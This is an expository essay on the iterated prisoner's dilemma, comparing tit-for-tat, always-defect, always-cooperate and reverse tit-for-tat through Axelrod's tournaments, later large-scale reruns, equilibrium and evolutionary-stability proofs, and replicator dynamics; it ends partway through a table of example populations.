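In a computer tournament, people submit strategies as programs. Each program plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program and usually against a copy of itself. The program with the highest total score wins, regardless of how many opponents it outscores.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod held his first tournament in 1979. Scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma sent in 14 programs, and he added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability each round. Each game lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, compared with 200 each for two that always defected.

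Tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, was the simplest of the 14 and won with an average of 504 points a game, according to the score table in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi averaged 500, and RANDOM came last with 276. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never being the first to defect. (The label is a bit generous. Stein and Amnon Rapoport's program defected in the last two rounds, so it got 600 points against tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat got 595.)

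None of the other three one-step rules took part, so tit-for-tat's most famous victory is not direct evidence of how it compares with them. Their absence is clear from the scores. ALLD would have beaten tit-for-tat 204 to 199, reverse tit-for-tat would have tied with it at 450 each, and ALLC would have earned about 300 against RANDOM, but no entry has scores like these.

The second tournament had 63 programs. Entrants had read Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament, but this time they did not know how long the games would last. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) work out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that each pair played five games, of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. John Maynard Smith entered a more forgiving version that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It came 24th, according to the notes in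 the Axelrod Python library.

Some entries choose moves at random, so the result of a single tournament depends partly on luck. Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran programs working again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program also mostly copies the opponent, but it can end a cycle of retaliation, and it switches to defection against an opponent that seems random or hostile. The original code for the first tournament is lost. Tit-for-tat comes fourth in a reconstruction shown in the Axelrod Python library's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament*.

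### Winning on points without winning a game

Tit-for-tat can win a tournament without outscoring any opponent because its opponents' points don't count against it. In the first tournament, a program by Feld outscored 12 of its 14 opponents, more than any other entry did, but came eleventh with an average of 328. It beat tit-for-tat by 285 to 280, but both scores were low, and the five-point margin made almost no difference to their averages. Tit-for-tat scored 595 or 600 against each of the other nice programs.

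Ranking the entries by games won instead of total points would have put tit-for-tat last. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* finds almost no correlation (−0.10) between the two rankings in Axelrod's first tournament, and a negative one (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs.

The eight nice programs, including tit-for-tat, all earned about 600 points against one another. Tit-for-tat finished ahead of the other seven because of its scores against two lower-ranked programs, by Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". It earned 597 points against each. No other nice program earned more than 433 against Graaskamp's, and only Tideman and Chieruzzi's earned more than 309 against Downing's.

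When only the eight nice programs compete, tit-for-tat ties for last place, although about four points out of nearly 4,800 separate it from the winner. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* also reports results for a two-stage format, in which the 15 programs play in three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat wins 11% of the time and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins 30%.

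A tournament's ranking can depend heavily on whether strategies play copies of themselves. The Axelrod Python library's *Access tournament results* describes a tournament between ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, with ten-round games and no games against copies. ALLD wins with 2.6 points a round, tit-for-tat and grim trigger get 2.3, and ALLC gets 2.0. If each strategy also played a copy of itself, ALLD would add only 10 points to its total, while the others would add 30 each. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would then tie for first place, and ALLD would come last.

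### Tournaments with every rule of a given memory

One way to avoid depending on who happens to enter is to include every strategy with a given memory. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* does this for players who see only the opponent's last move. All eight combinations of rule and opening move take part, and they also play against themselves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no errors, their long-run averages per round work out as follows, with and without the two versions of reverse tit-for-tat:

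| Strategy | All eight | Without reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **ALLD, with either opening** | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat, opening with defection** | 2.69 | – |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation** | 2.06 | – |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| **ALLC, with either opening** | 1.50 | 2.00 |

ALLD comes first in both columns. In fact it has the highest total under all 17 sets of payoffs in the study.

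The study also runs an elimination contest, in which every strategy that scores below the average drops out and the rest play again, until one is left or all the survivors tie. ALLD narrowly wins this too with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat's long-run score is 2.25, the same as the average of the whole field, but in 200-round games it totals 3,599 points against an average of 3,600, so it is eliminated in the first stage.

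Without the two versions of reverse tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat would win. The average would fall to 2.14, and only tit-for-tat and ALLD would survive the first round. Tit-for-tat would then earn 3 a round against its own copy, while ALLD would earn 1 against everyone. Including reverse tit-for-tat therefore changes the winner of this contest, although reverse tit-for-tat does not win under any of the 17 sets of payoffs.

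A small change in the payoffs has the same effect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat wins the elimination contest even with all eight strategies present. The study finds that when S is 0, tit-for-tat wins if T − R is no larger than P, and ALLD wins otherwise.

Tit-for-tat also does better when strategies can remember their own last move. This gives 32 strategies, counting different opening moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat and grim trigger tie for first place in the elimination contest, although ALLD still has the highest total in the opening round.

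Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found much the same with these 32 strategies in games of 1,000 rounds. They did not test the smaller class that sees only the opponent's last move. ALLD won the tournament. They then repeated the process over many generations, increasing or decreasing each strategy's number of copies according to its score. ALLD declined because it had exploited strategies that do not respond to defection, and those soon died out. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift did well.

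The reversal shows the limit of any tournament, which measures only how well a strategy scores against a given field. We can't infer from a high score whether the strategy would keep winning once the losers had gone, or whether a population that used it would last.

Tit-for-tat has more serious rivals among strategies with longer memories. Mathieu and Delahaye took the 1,024 strategies that use the player's own last move and the opponent's last two, and added other strategies to them one at a time. Tit-for-tat came 13th. A version of tit-for-tat that defects forever once an opponent has defected twice in a row came first. Mathieu and Delahaye conclude that tit-for-tat is not severe enough and that grim trigger is a little too severe. They cite Li, Hingston and Kendall's 2011 paper on designing strategies for competitions as an earlier attempt to improve on tit-for-tat.

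### Changing the field

One objection to tournament evidence is that a ranking mostly reflects which strategies were entered. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that other tournament designs could have produced very different results from Axelrod's. Researchers can test this objection by changing the entries and checking whether the ranking holds.

Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament, adding to its 63 programs every possible selection of one, two, three or four newcomers from 209 more recent strategies. This made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. No other program from the original field did nearly as well.

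This is good evidence that Axelrod's result did not depend on one or two entries happening to be missing. It is a mild test, though, because four newcomers leave 94% of the field unchanged. That field suits tit-for-tat, since its programs cooperate in 75% of their moves and many were written by people who knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, tit-for-tat was not in the top 16. The best of Axelrod's original entries was Borufsen's program, which came 16th.

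The newer strategies come from the Axelrod Python library, whose documentation now lists 243. The library includes all four one-step rules, so they can be compared directly in a large field. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament of 200-round games between 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. The strategies included ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat and both versions of reverse tit-for-tat.

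None of the four rules reached the top 15 on points, either without errors or when 5% of moves went wrong. Without errors, always-defect outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, which put it in the top two by games won. Tit-for-tat outscored none of its opponents, as always, and this time it never won a tournament on points.

Computer-trained strategies took the top 11 places. The winner, which averaged 2.96 points a round, chooses each move from a lookup table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Like tit-for-tat, it never defects first, but it also learns to exploit opponents that allow it.

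### What winning strategies have in common

The broadest study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), covers about 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 randomly chosen strategies. Game lengths and error rates varied between tournaments. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. Tit-for-tat was not among the top 15 in any kind, with or without errors, and whether the games had a fixed length or could end at any time.

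Because the fields vary so much, the results can also show which kinds of behaviour go with success. The table gives the correlation between how often a strategy cooperates after each outcome and how high it finishes, alongside what the four rules do. A positive number means that strategies which cooperate more after that outcome tend to finish higher. The tournaments with errors have error rates of up to 10%.

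| Last round | No errors | With errors | Tit-for-tat | ALLD | ALLC | Reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.50 | +0.21 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Only the opponent defected | −0.23 | −0.34 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Only the player defected | −0.13 | −0.23 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Both defected | −0.41 | −0.55 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

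Tit-for-tat matches the more successful pattern in three of the four situations. It differs only when the player has just defected against a cooperator, where more successful strategies tend to keep defecting. ALLD also matches in three, but its one mismatch, defecting after mutual cooperation, has the strongest correlation of all when there are no errors. ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat match in only one situation each. These are separate correlations across a very mixed set of strategies, so they can't rank the four rules, but they suggest why reverse tit-for-tat would do poorly in a large field.

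Grim trigger fits the pattern in all four situations. Harper and colleagues also got grim trigger when they trained a strategy that could use only each player's last move and had a fixed response to each outcome. Tit-for-tat therefore seems to return to cooperation too quickly, at least when nobody makes mistakes.

Across all entries, forgiveness (cooperating after an opponent's defection) is associated with lower rankings, but many tournament winners forgive about half the time, especially when there are errors. This correlation probably partly reflects strategies such as ALLC, which forgive every defection and do badly, so forgiving some defections can still benefit a strategy.

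Glynatsi and colleagues also find that, in most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperates about as often as the average entrant. They suggest this helps explain tit-for-tat's early success, because a player who copies opponents cooperates about as often as they do.

Errors weaken this advantage. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a mistake in 1% of moves, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and tit-for-tat in 70%. Borufsen's program, which had a way to end cycles of retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known that moves could go wrong.

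## Evidence from proofs about equilibrium and stability

A proof can cover every possible opponent, which a tournament can't. The basic test is whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no newcomer to a population using it can earn more than the residents earn from each other.

### Which of the four are equilibria

ALLD passes this test for any continuation probability. ALLD players defect no matter what the newcomer does, so the newcomer loses P − S each time it cooperates. ALLC always fails, because a newcomer who defects earns T in every round while the residents earn R.

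Reverse tit-for-tat always fails too. Its users cooperate after every defection, so a constant defector earns T against them in every round, except the first if they open with defection. When they play each other, they earn R and P in alternate rounds.

Whether tit-for-tat passes depends on how likely the game is to continue. The residents copy the newcomer's last move, so the newcomer always faces either a resident who is about to cooperate or one who is about to defect. Some best plan makes the same choice every time in each of these situations, which leaves only three plans to compare. A newcomer who always cooperates earns R. One who always defects earns T once and P from then on. One who defects whenever the resident is about to cooperate, and cooperates whenever the resident is about to defect, earns T and S by turns. With later rounds discounted by δ, the average payoffs from constant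 defection and from alternating are

(1 − δ)T + δP and (T + δS)/(1 + δ).

Neither of these is more than R if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives the same pair of thresholds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/2 and 2/3, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium if games last at least three rounds on average. In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b.

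It is easy to check only for constant defection and miss the higher threshold. At δ = 0.6, a constant defector averages 2.6 against tit-for-tat, which is less than 3, but a newcomer who alternates averages 5/1.6, or about 3.1. That newcomer is in fact playing suspicious tit-for-tat. The threshold therefore depends on which strategies newcomers can use:

| Strategies open to the newcomer | Lowest δ at which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium |
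|---|---|
| ALLC and ALLD | 0.50 |
| ALLC, ALLD and reverse tit-for-tat | 0.55 |
| The same, plus suspicious tit-for-tat | 0.67 |
| Every possible strategy | 0.67 |

Including reverse tit-for-tat makes a small difference here. Against tit-for-tat, it averages only 2.25 points per round over a repeating four-round cycle, but it earns the 5 before the 0, and early points count for more in a short game.

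The opening move makes a much bigger difference. In a population of suspicious tit-for-tat players, residents earn P in every round, while a newcomer playing ordinary tit-for-tat alternates between S and T. Suspicious tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium only if δ is at most (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 with these payoffs, so the game must be very short.

### Whether retaliation is worth carrying out

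Nobody defects in a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, so the Nash test doesn't show whether a player who met a defection would want to retaliate. Subgame perfection is a stricter test. It requires each strategy in a pair to be a best reply to the other for the rest of the game after every possible history, including histories the two strategies would never produce.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat, that δ is 0.9, and that Bob has just defected while Ann cooperated. Ann must now defect, while Bob copies her last move and cooperates. From then on they take turns defecting, and Ann averages 5/1.9, or 2.63. If she ignored the defection and cooperated, both would go back to cooperating and she would average 3. She would therefore prefer not to retaliate, even though only the prospect of retaliation gives Bob a reason to cooperate.

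Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, work out exactly when tit-for-tat avoids this problem. Whenever Ann has just cooperated, Bob will cooperate next, whatever he did himself. If he has also just cooperated, tit-for-tat has Ann cooperate, and she earns R from then on. If he has just defected, it has her defect, and she earns T and S by turns. Bob's future behaviour is the same in both cases, so the most that Ann can earn is the same too. If tit-for-tat is her best reply in both, it must pay her equally:

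R = (T + δS)/(1 + δ), which gives δ = (T − R)/(R − S).

Now suppose that Ann has just defected, so that Bob will defect next. Tit-for-tat earns her P in every round if he has just defected too, and S and T by turns if he has just cooperated. These must also be equal:

P = (S + δT)/(1 + δ), which gives δ = (P − S)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect for any δ, because δ would have to equal both 2/3 and 1/4. The two values are equal only if T + S = R + P, which among prisoner's dilemmas holds only for the donation game (with or without a constant added to every payoff). In the donation game both values are c/b.

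The donation game also shows why only one value of δ works. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, which is worth δb today. If δb is more than c, she prefers to cooperate even when she is supposed to retaliate. If it is less, she prefers to defect even when she is supposed to cooperate. She is indifferent only if δb equals c, and then any sequence of moves is a best reply to tit-for-tat. Kalai and colleagues call this equilibrium "accidental".

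They also prove that the difficulty extends beyond tit-for-tat. They call a strategy "reactive" if it ignores the player's own past moves, even if it uses the opponent's entire record, which is broader than the usual definition. If Bob's strategy is reactive in this sense, Ann follows any strategy she likes, and the pair remains subgame perfect when Ann's δ changes slightly, then both must defect in every round.

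The proof builds on the argument about Ann's two cases. Bob's own past moves don't affect what he does next, so they can't affect how much Ann can earn from now on. Two different sequences of payoffs may be worth the same at a single value of δ, but not over a whole range of values, so the payoffs must match round by round. Because T, R, P and S are all different, the moves must match too. Bob's moves therefore don't affect later play, and he earns the most by defecting in every round. Ann can do no better than defect as well.

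So ALLD is the only one of the four strategies that stays subgame perfect when δ changes slightly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the other reactive equilibria are not reasonable solutions to the game. This seems too harsh for players who never make mistakes, since they never reach the situations in which tit-for-tat prescribes a bad move. The objection is serious for players who do make mistakes, and it arises for the same reason as the cycles of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, because neither player considers who defected first.

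Letting players see their own last move removes the problem. Under grim trigger, a player who has defected knows that cooperating won't prevent punishment, so both players are willing to keep defecting forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2.

### Strategies that slip in unopposed

Biologists want to know whether a strategy that has taken over a population will persist when mutants appear. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if the residents earn strictly more than any sufficiently rare mutant. A mutant can fail in two ways. It may earn less against the residents than they earn against each other, or it may earn the same against them but less against copies of itself than the residents earn against it.

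A weaker condition, neutral stability, requires only that no rare mutant does better. Tit-for-tat meets it when δ is above 2/3, and ALLD always meets it.

Tit-for-tat falls short of the stronger condition because it has no advantage over ALLC. In a population of these two strategies, everyone cooperates in every round and earns R, so ALLC's share can rise or fall by chance, which is called neutral drift. This does no harm while ALLC is rare, but defectors can exploit ALLC players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, an ALLD mutant averages 5 a round against ALLC and 1.4 against tit-for-tat, so it does better than the residents, who earn 3, once ALLC's share passes 44%.

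ALLD has a similar weakness. In an ALLD population, suspicious tit-for-tat always defects and earns P like everyone else. Once its share has drifted high enough, a mutant that opens with cooperation can invade because it meets enough partners who cooperate in return. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) give the example of a rule that cooperates twice and then copies its partner's previous move. At δ = 0.9, this rule can invade when about 10% of the population uses suspicious tit-for-tat. Ordinary tit-for-tat needs only about 7%, because it starts defecting against ALLD players one round sooner, although it alternates between cooperation and defection with suspicious tit-for-tat players instead of settling into mutual cooperation.

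A population can therefore go from tit-for-tat to ALLC, to ALLD, to suspicious tit-for-tat and back to tit-for-tat, using only rules that depend on the opponent's last move. The cycle doesn't require reverse tit-for-tat.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that every strategy without randomness has this kind of weakness. A neutral mutant can always arise because two copies of a fixed rule always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant that differs from the residents only in situations that never come up in that sequence earns exactly what they earn.

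Such a mutant may not stay neutral if a third strategy is present. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, behaves exactly like tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players. But if a few players use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects on the first move, tit-for-tat takes turns defecting with them and averages about 2.5 in a long game. Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the first defection and soon averages nearly 3, so it has the advantage. Axelrod had concluded that reciprocal cooperation was evolutionarily stable, and Boyd and Lorberbaum say that their result casts doubt on several of his conclusions.

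García and van Veelen use the term "indirect invasion" for cases where a neutral mutant makes it possible for a second mutant to spread that couldn't have spread by itself. They proved in 2016 that if the game is likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded this way. Their theorem covers all fixed rules, however much the player remembers, and finite mixtures of them. It would also apply to more intelligent players, since it already covers every strategy they might think of. The theorem doesn't establish how long a population stays at an equilibrium before the right mutants appear, which could be a very long time.

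### Why mistakes can make a strategy stable

These mutants are neutral only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Boyd returned to the problem in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every possible history occurs sooner or later, and a mutant that behaves differently after some history will eventually earn a different amount. He shows that a fixed rule can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history.

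ALLD has this property. If an ALLD player cooperates by mistake with a suspicious tit-for-tat player, the suspicious player cooperates in the next round and earns S instead of P. Suspicious tit-for-tat therefore does slightly worse than ALLD in an ALLD population, so selection now opposes its spread by drift. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and one mistake in a hundred moves, the disadvantage is only about a hundredth of a point per round, which chance events in a small population could easily outweigh.

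Ordinary tit-for-tat does not have the property, as the argument about Ann and Bob shows. In a tit-for-tat population without errors, ALLC does only as well as tit-for-tat. Errors make ALLC the best reply to tit-for-tat, so ALLC spreads by selection, and tit-for-tat is no longer even a Nash equilibrium in a long game.

Boyd found that a modified version of tit-for-tat does qualify. One well-known modification is contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund discuss in *The logic of contrition* (1997). Under this rule, a player who defects without justification loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. If Ann defects by mistake, she accepts Bob's retaliation and cooperates, so he has no reason to retaliate again. The rule works well as long as both players agree about what happened. It becomes vulnerable if Bob thinks Ann defected when she knows she cooperated, because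 they then disagree about who is in the wrong.

The claim that no strategy is safe from invasion doesn't contradict the claim that some are stable. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes in play, because without them a stepping-stone invasion is always possible. Boyd's result doesn't favour cooperation, since ALLD and the modified tit-for-tat are both stable in his analysis.

### How forgiving an equilibrium strategy can be

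Retaliating after every defection is more than is needed to sustain cooperation. In the donation game without discounting, full cooperation is a best reply to any player whose degree of reciprocity is at least c/b. For a player at (1, q), who always repays cooperation, that degree is 1 − q, so a population of these players is in equilibrium if

q ≤ 1 − c/b.

If a cooperator gives up a third of what the other player receives, players can forgive up to two defections in three. Tit-for-tat (q = 0) is the least forgiving strategy in this family, which excludes ALLC (q = 1).

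For general payoffs, q has two limits, one for each way of exploiting a forgiving player. A constant defector earns qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P). A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns T in one round and, in the next, R with probability q and S otherwise. This averages no more than R if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Generous tit-for-tat sets q to the smaller of the two limits. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second limit is smaller, at 1/3, so alternation is again the greater danger. At q = 0.4, a constant defector averages 2.6 and an alternating player 3.1, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

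These limits assume that the future counts as much as the present. If it counts for less, players have to forgive less. Under the conditions that Hilbe and colleagues give for discounted games, the limit for these payoffs is 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 at δ = 0.9. The limit reaches 0 at δ = 2/3, and for any smaller δ even tit-for-tat is too forgiving.

Hilbe and colleagues call a strategy a partner if two copies of it cooperate fully, and if an opponent can never earn more than R against it and can earn R only when the player does too. They call a strategy a rival if it never earns less than its opponent. In an endless game without discounting, the reactive rivals are the strategies with q = 0, which never cooperate right after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival, ALLD is only a rival, and ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat are neither. If the game may end, tit-for-tat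 is a partner but not a rival, because it can earn less than its opponent in the first round and never make up the difference.

The strict and generous ends of the family differ when players make mistakes. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two players with q = 1/3 still cooperate in 97% of their moves, because one of them usually forgives soon, while two tit-for-tat players cooperate in only 50%. Glynatsi and colleagues, studying longer memories, find that as errors become very rare, almost all the partners remain approximate equilibria, meaning that a newcomer can gain only a negligible amount.

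If errors happen at some fixed rate, however small, the exact requirement is stricter. If the residents' degree of reciprocity is above c/b, a newcomer who never retaliates does better than they do. The residents' strategy is a best reply to itself only if its degree of reciprocity is exactly c/b, in which case every reply earns the same. Generous tit-for-tat, adjusted slightly for the error rate, meets this condition, but it sustains cooperation rather weakly because it only makes other players indifferent.

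### Longer memories, and a full list of equilibria

These results hold even against newcomers with better memories. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that if a player looks only at the opponent's last n moves, the opponent has a best reply that uses no randomness and depends only on their own last n moves, so remembering anything else gives no advantage. For n = 1, there are just four such replies to check: always cooperate, always defect, alternate, and keep repeating the first move.

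The next result limits how forgiving a player with a longer memory can be in the donation game. If the player only counts how many of the opponent's last n moves were defections, it must cooperate when there were none, and after k defections it can cooperate with probability at most 1 − kc/(nb). For example, if c is half of b and the player remembers two moves, the chance of cooperating can be at most 75% after one defection and 50% after two.

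Tit-for-two-tats breaks this rule, because its users still cooperate with certainty after one defection in two moves. A newcomer who defects every other round is never punished. They receive b every round and lose c in only half of the rounds, so they earn more than the residents, who get b − c per round.

Lesigang and colleagues find every reactive strategy that is an equilibrium against itself, rather than looking for strategies that support cooperation. Their result covers any game where a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own move and another that depends on the other player's move. Their central step is to show that what a reactive strategy earns against itself is an average of what ALLC and ALLD would earn against it, weighted by how often the strategy cooperates and defects. An average can equal the larger of two numbers only if all the weight is on the larger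 one or the two are equal. So a reactive strategy is an equilibrium if, when it plays itself, it makes only moves that are best replies.

For the donation game, this leaves three kinds of equilibrium:

| Moves that two copies make in the long run | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only cooperation | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat |
| Only defection | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | ALLD |
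| Both | p − q = c/b | A player at (2/3, 1/3), if c/b = 1/3 |

On the square of reactive strategies, the three kinds form a single line. It runs from ALLD along the edge where q = 0, crosses the middle of the square to generous tit-for-tat at (1, 1 − c/b), and then follows the edge where p = 1 to tit-for-tat. The equilibria on the square are exactly the strategies on this line, though tit-for-tat has to open with cooperation to be one, since its opening move decides what two copies do.

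No point on the line has a negative degree of reciprocity. So in the donation game, a newcomer can beat not only reverse tit-for-tat but any strategy that cooperates even slightly less after cooperation than after defection. Leaving these strategies, which make up half of the square, out of a model removes no equilibria, though it may well change how a population moves between them.

### A rule that uses both tit-for-tat and its reverse

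Reverse tit-for-tat is useful as part of a longer rule. Yi and colleagues list three requirements for a good fixed rule when errors are possible but rare. Two copies of the rule should cooperate almost all the time (efficiency). The rule should earn clearly more than ALLC when the two meet, so that ALLC can't drift into the population (distinguishability). And no opponent should be able to trap the rule in a repeating loop where it earns less than the opponent (defensibility).

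None of the rules that use one round of memory or less does all three. The four strategies, and win-stay-lose-shift for comparison, do as follows:

| Rule | Efficiency | Distinguishability | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | Yes | No | No |
| **ALLD** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Tit-for-tat** | No | No | Yes |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | No | Yes | No |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Yes | Yes | No |

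Yi and colleagues then tested all 65,536 fixed rules that use both players' last two moves. Four passed, and they differ only in what they do after both players defect by mistake in the same round. Only one of the four also recovers from that double mistake when it plays against a copy of itself.

A player using this rule normally plays tit-for-tat. After making a mistake, the player switches to reverse tit-for-tat, and goes back to tit-for-tat when both players are cooperating again, or when the opponent has defected twice in a row against the player's cooperation. Suppose that Ann and Bob both use it, and Ann defects by mistake:

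| Round | Ann | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 2 | Defects, reversing Bob's move | Defects, copying Ann's | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates, reversing Bob's move | Defects, copying Ann's | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Cooperates, reversing Bob's move | Cooperates, copying Ann's | 3 and 3 |

This is the same four-round loop that tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat always follow when they meet. When the loop reaches mutual cooperation, Ann leaves it by returning to tit-for-tat. Each player earns 6 points instead of 9 in the first three rounds, and the mistake has no further effect.

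The switch also stops ALLC from drifting in. If Ann defects by mistake against an ALLC player, that player keeps cooperating, and Ann, doing the opposite, keeps defecting until one of them makes another mistake. When errors are very rare, Ann defects in about a third of all rounds, so she averages 3.67. The ALLC player averages 2, which is less than the almost 3 that residents earn from each other.

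When Ann cooperates in rounds 3 and 4 with a player who has just defected, her risk is limited. She does this only after her own mistake, which Bob can't cause, and if he takes advantage of it by defecting again, she returns to tit-for-tat. The rule needs two rounds of memory because, to know that she made a mistake, Ann has to compare her last move with the move of Bob's that she should have copied.

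Efficiency and defensibility are enough to make the rule a Nash equilibrium in the limit of very rare errors. Defensibility means that an opponent never averages more than the player. Since the two players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 2R, the opponent can't average more than R, which it would already earn by using the same rule. This argument holds only when games are long compared with the time between mistakes, a demanding condition for most real relationships. Yi and colleagues also tested the rule in an evolutionary model alongside the 16 rules with one round of memory, and it took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of the starting mixes they tried. They lacked the computing power to test it against the other two-round rules, which would have been a harder test.

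### Which equilibrium a population reaches

These proofs rule out ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat as strategies for a whole population under all conditions, but they are much less helpful in choosing among the remaining strategies. At δ = 0.9, ALLD and tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria, although everyone earns 1 in an ALLD population and 3 in a tit-for-tat population. There are countless other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, if δ is high enough, then every combination of average payoffs that the game allows is produced by some equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least P.

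A proof that a strategy is an equilibrium also doesn't show how people came to use it. A single newcomer to an ALLD population gains nothing by cooperating, but a group of tit-for-tat players who mostly met each other could still spread. Random mutation mostly produces strategies that aren't equilibria, because the conditions require exact values such as p = 1 or q = 0, so a population can at best come close to an equilibrium.

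Lesigang and colleagues simulated a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative move. How common each kind of equilibrium became depended on how often mutation produced something close to it and how well it resisted other mutants. Strategies that make every reply equally good were the easiest to displace and stayed rare. García and van Veelen similarly conclude from their theorem that if a population can leave every equilibrium, the amount of cooperation over time depends less on how sophisticated the strategies are than on which new strategies people try and how often.

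## Models of evolution in very large populations

ALLD and tit-for-tat are both equilibria, so predicting which one a population will reach requires a rule for how strategies spread. Models of evolution add such a rule. In the simplest of them, the population is so large that chance averages out, and the current shares of the strategies determine all later ones.

### The replicator equation

The usual rule is the replicator equation, which Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, credit to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. If a strategy has share x and earns π, and the population as a whole averages π̄, then the share changes at the rate

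x(π − π̄).

If 20% of the population uses a strategy that earns 2.5 when the average is 2, that strategy's share therefore grows at first by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, per unit of time. The share of a strategy that earns less than the average shrinks, and the share of one that nobody uses stays at zero.

Biologists interpret the payoff as a number of offspring, but the equation also describes people who imitate each other. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, derive it by assuming that players occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and, if that player did better, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference.

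If ALLC and ALLD are the only strategies, ALLD always earns more and takes over. Adding tit-for-tat makes the outcome depend on the population's initial mix of strategies.

### ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat

Brandt and Sigmund solve this case for the donation game. Without errors, tit-for-tat earns more than ALLC whenever there are ALLD players about, because it cooperates with them only once. ALLC in turn earns more than ALLD if tit-for-tat's share t is above c/(δb). Putting these together, and as long as some ALLD players remain, tit-for-tat's own share grows if

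t > (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c)),

and shrinks if t is lower. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/18, or 5.6%. How the rest of the population divides between ALLC and ALLD affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

The solution also makes it possible to calculate where each population ends up. Here are four that start with 60% ALLC:

| Tit-for-tat at the start | ALLD at the start | ALLD at its peak | Final population |
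|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 100% | All ALLD |
| 6% | 34% | 93% | Tit-for-tat, with about one ALLC player in a billion |
| 10% | 30% | 81% | 99.3% tit-for-tat, 0.7% ALLC |
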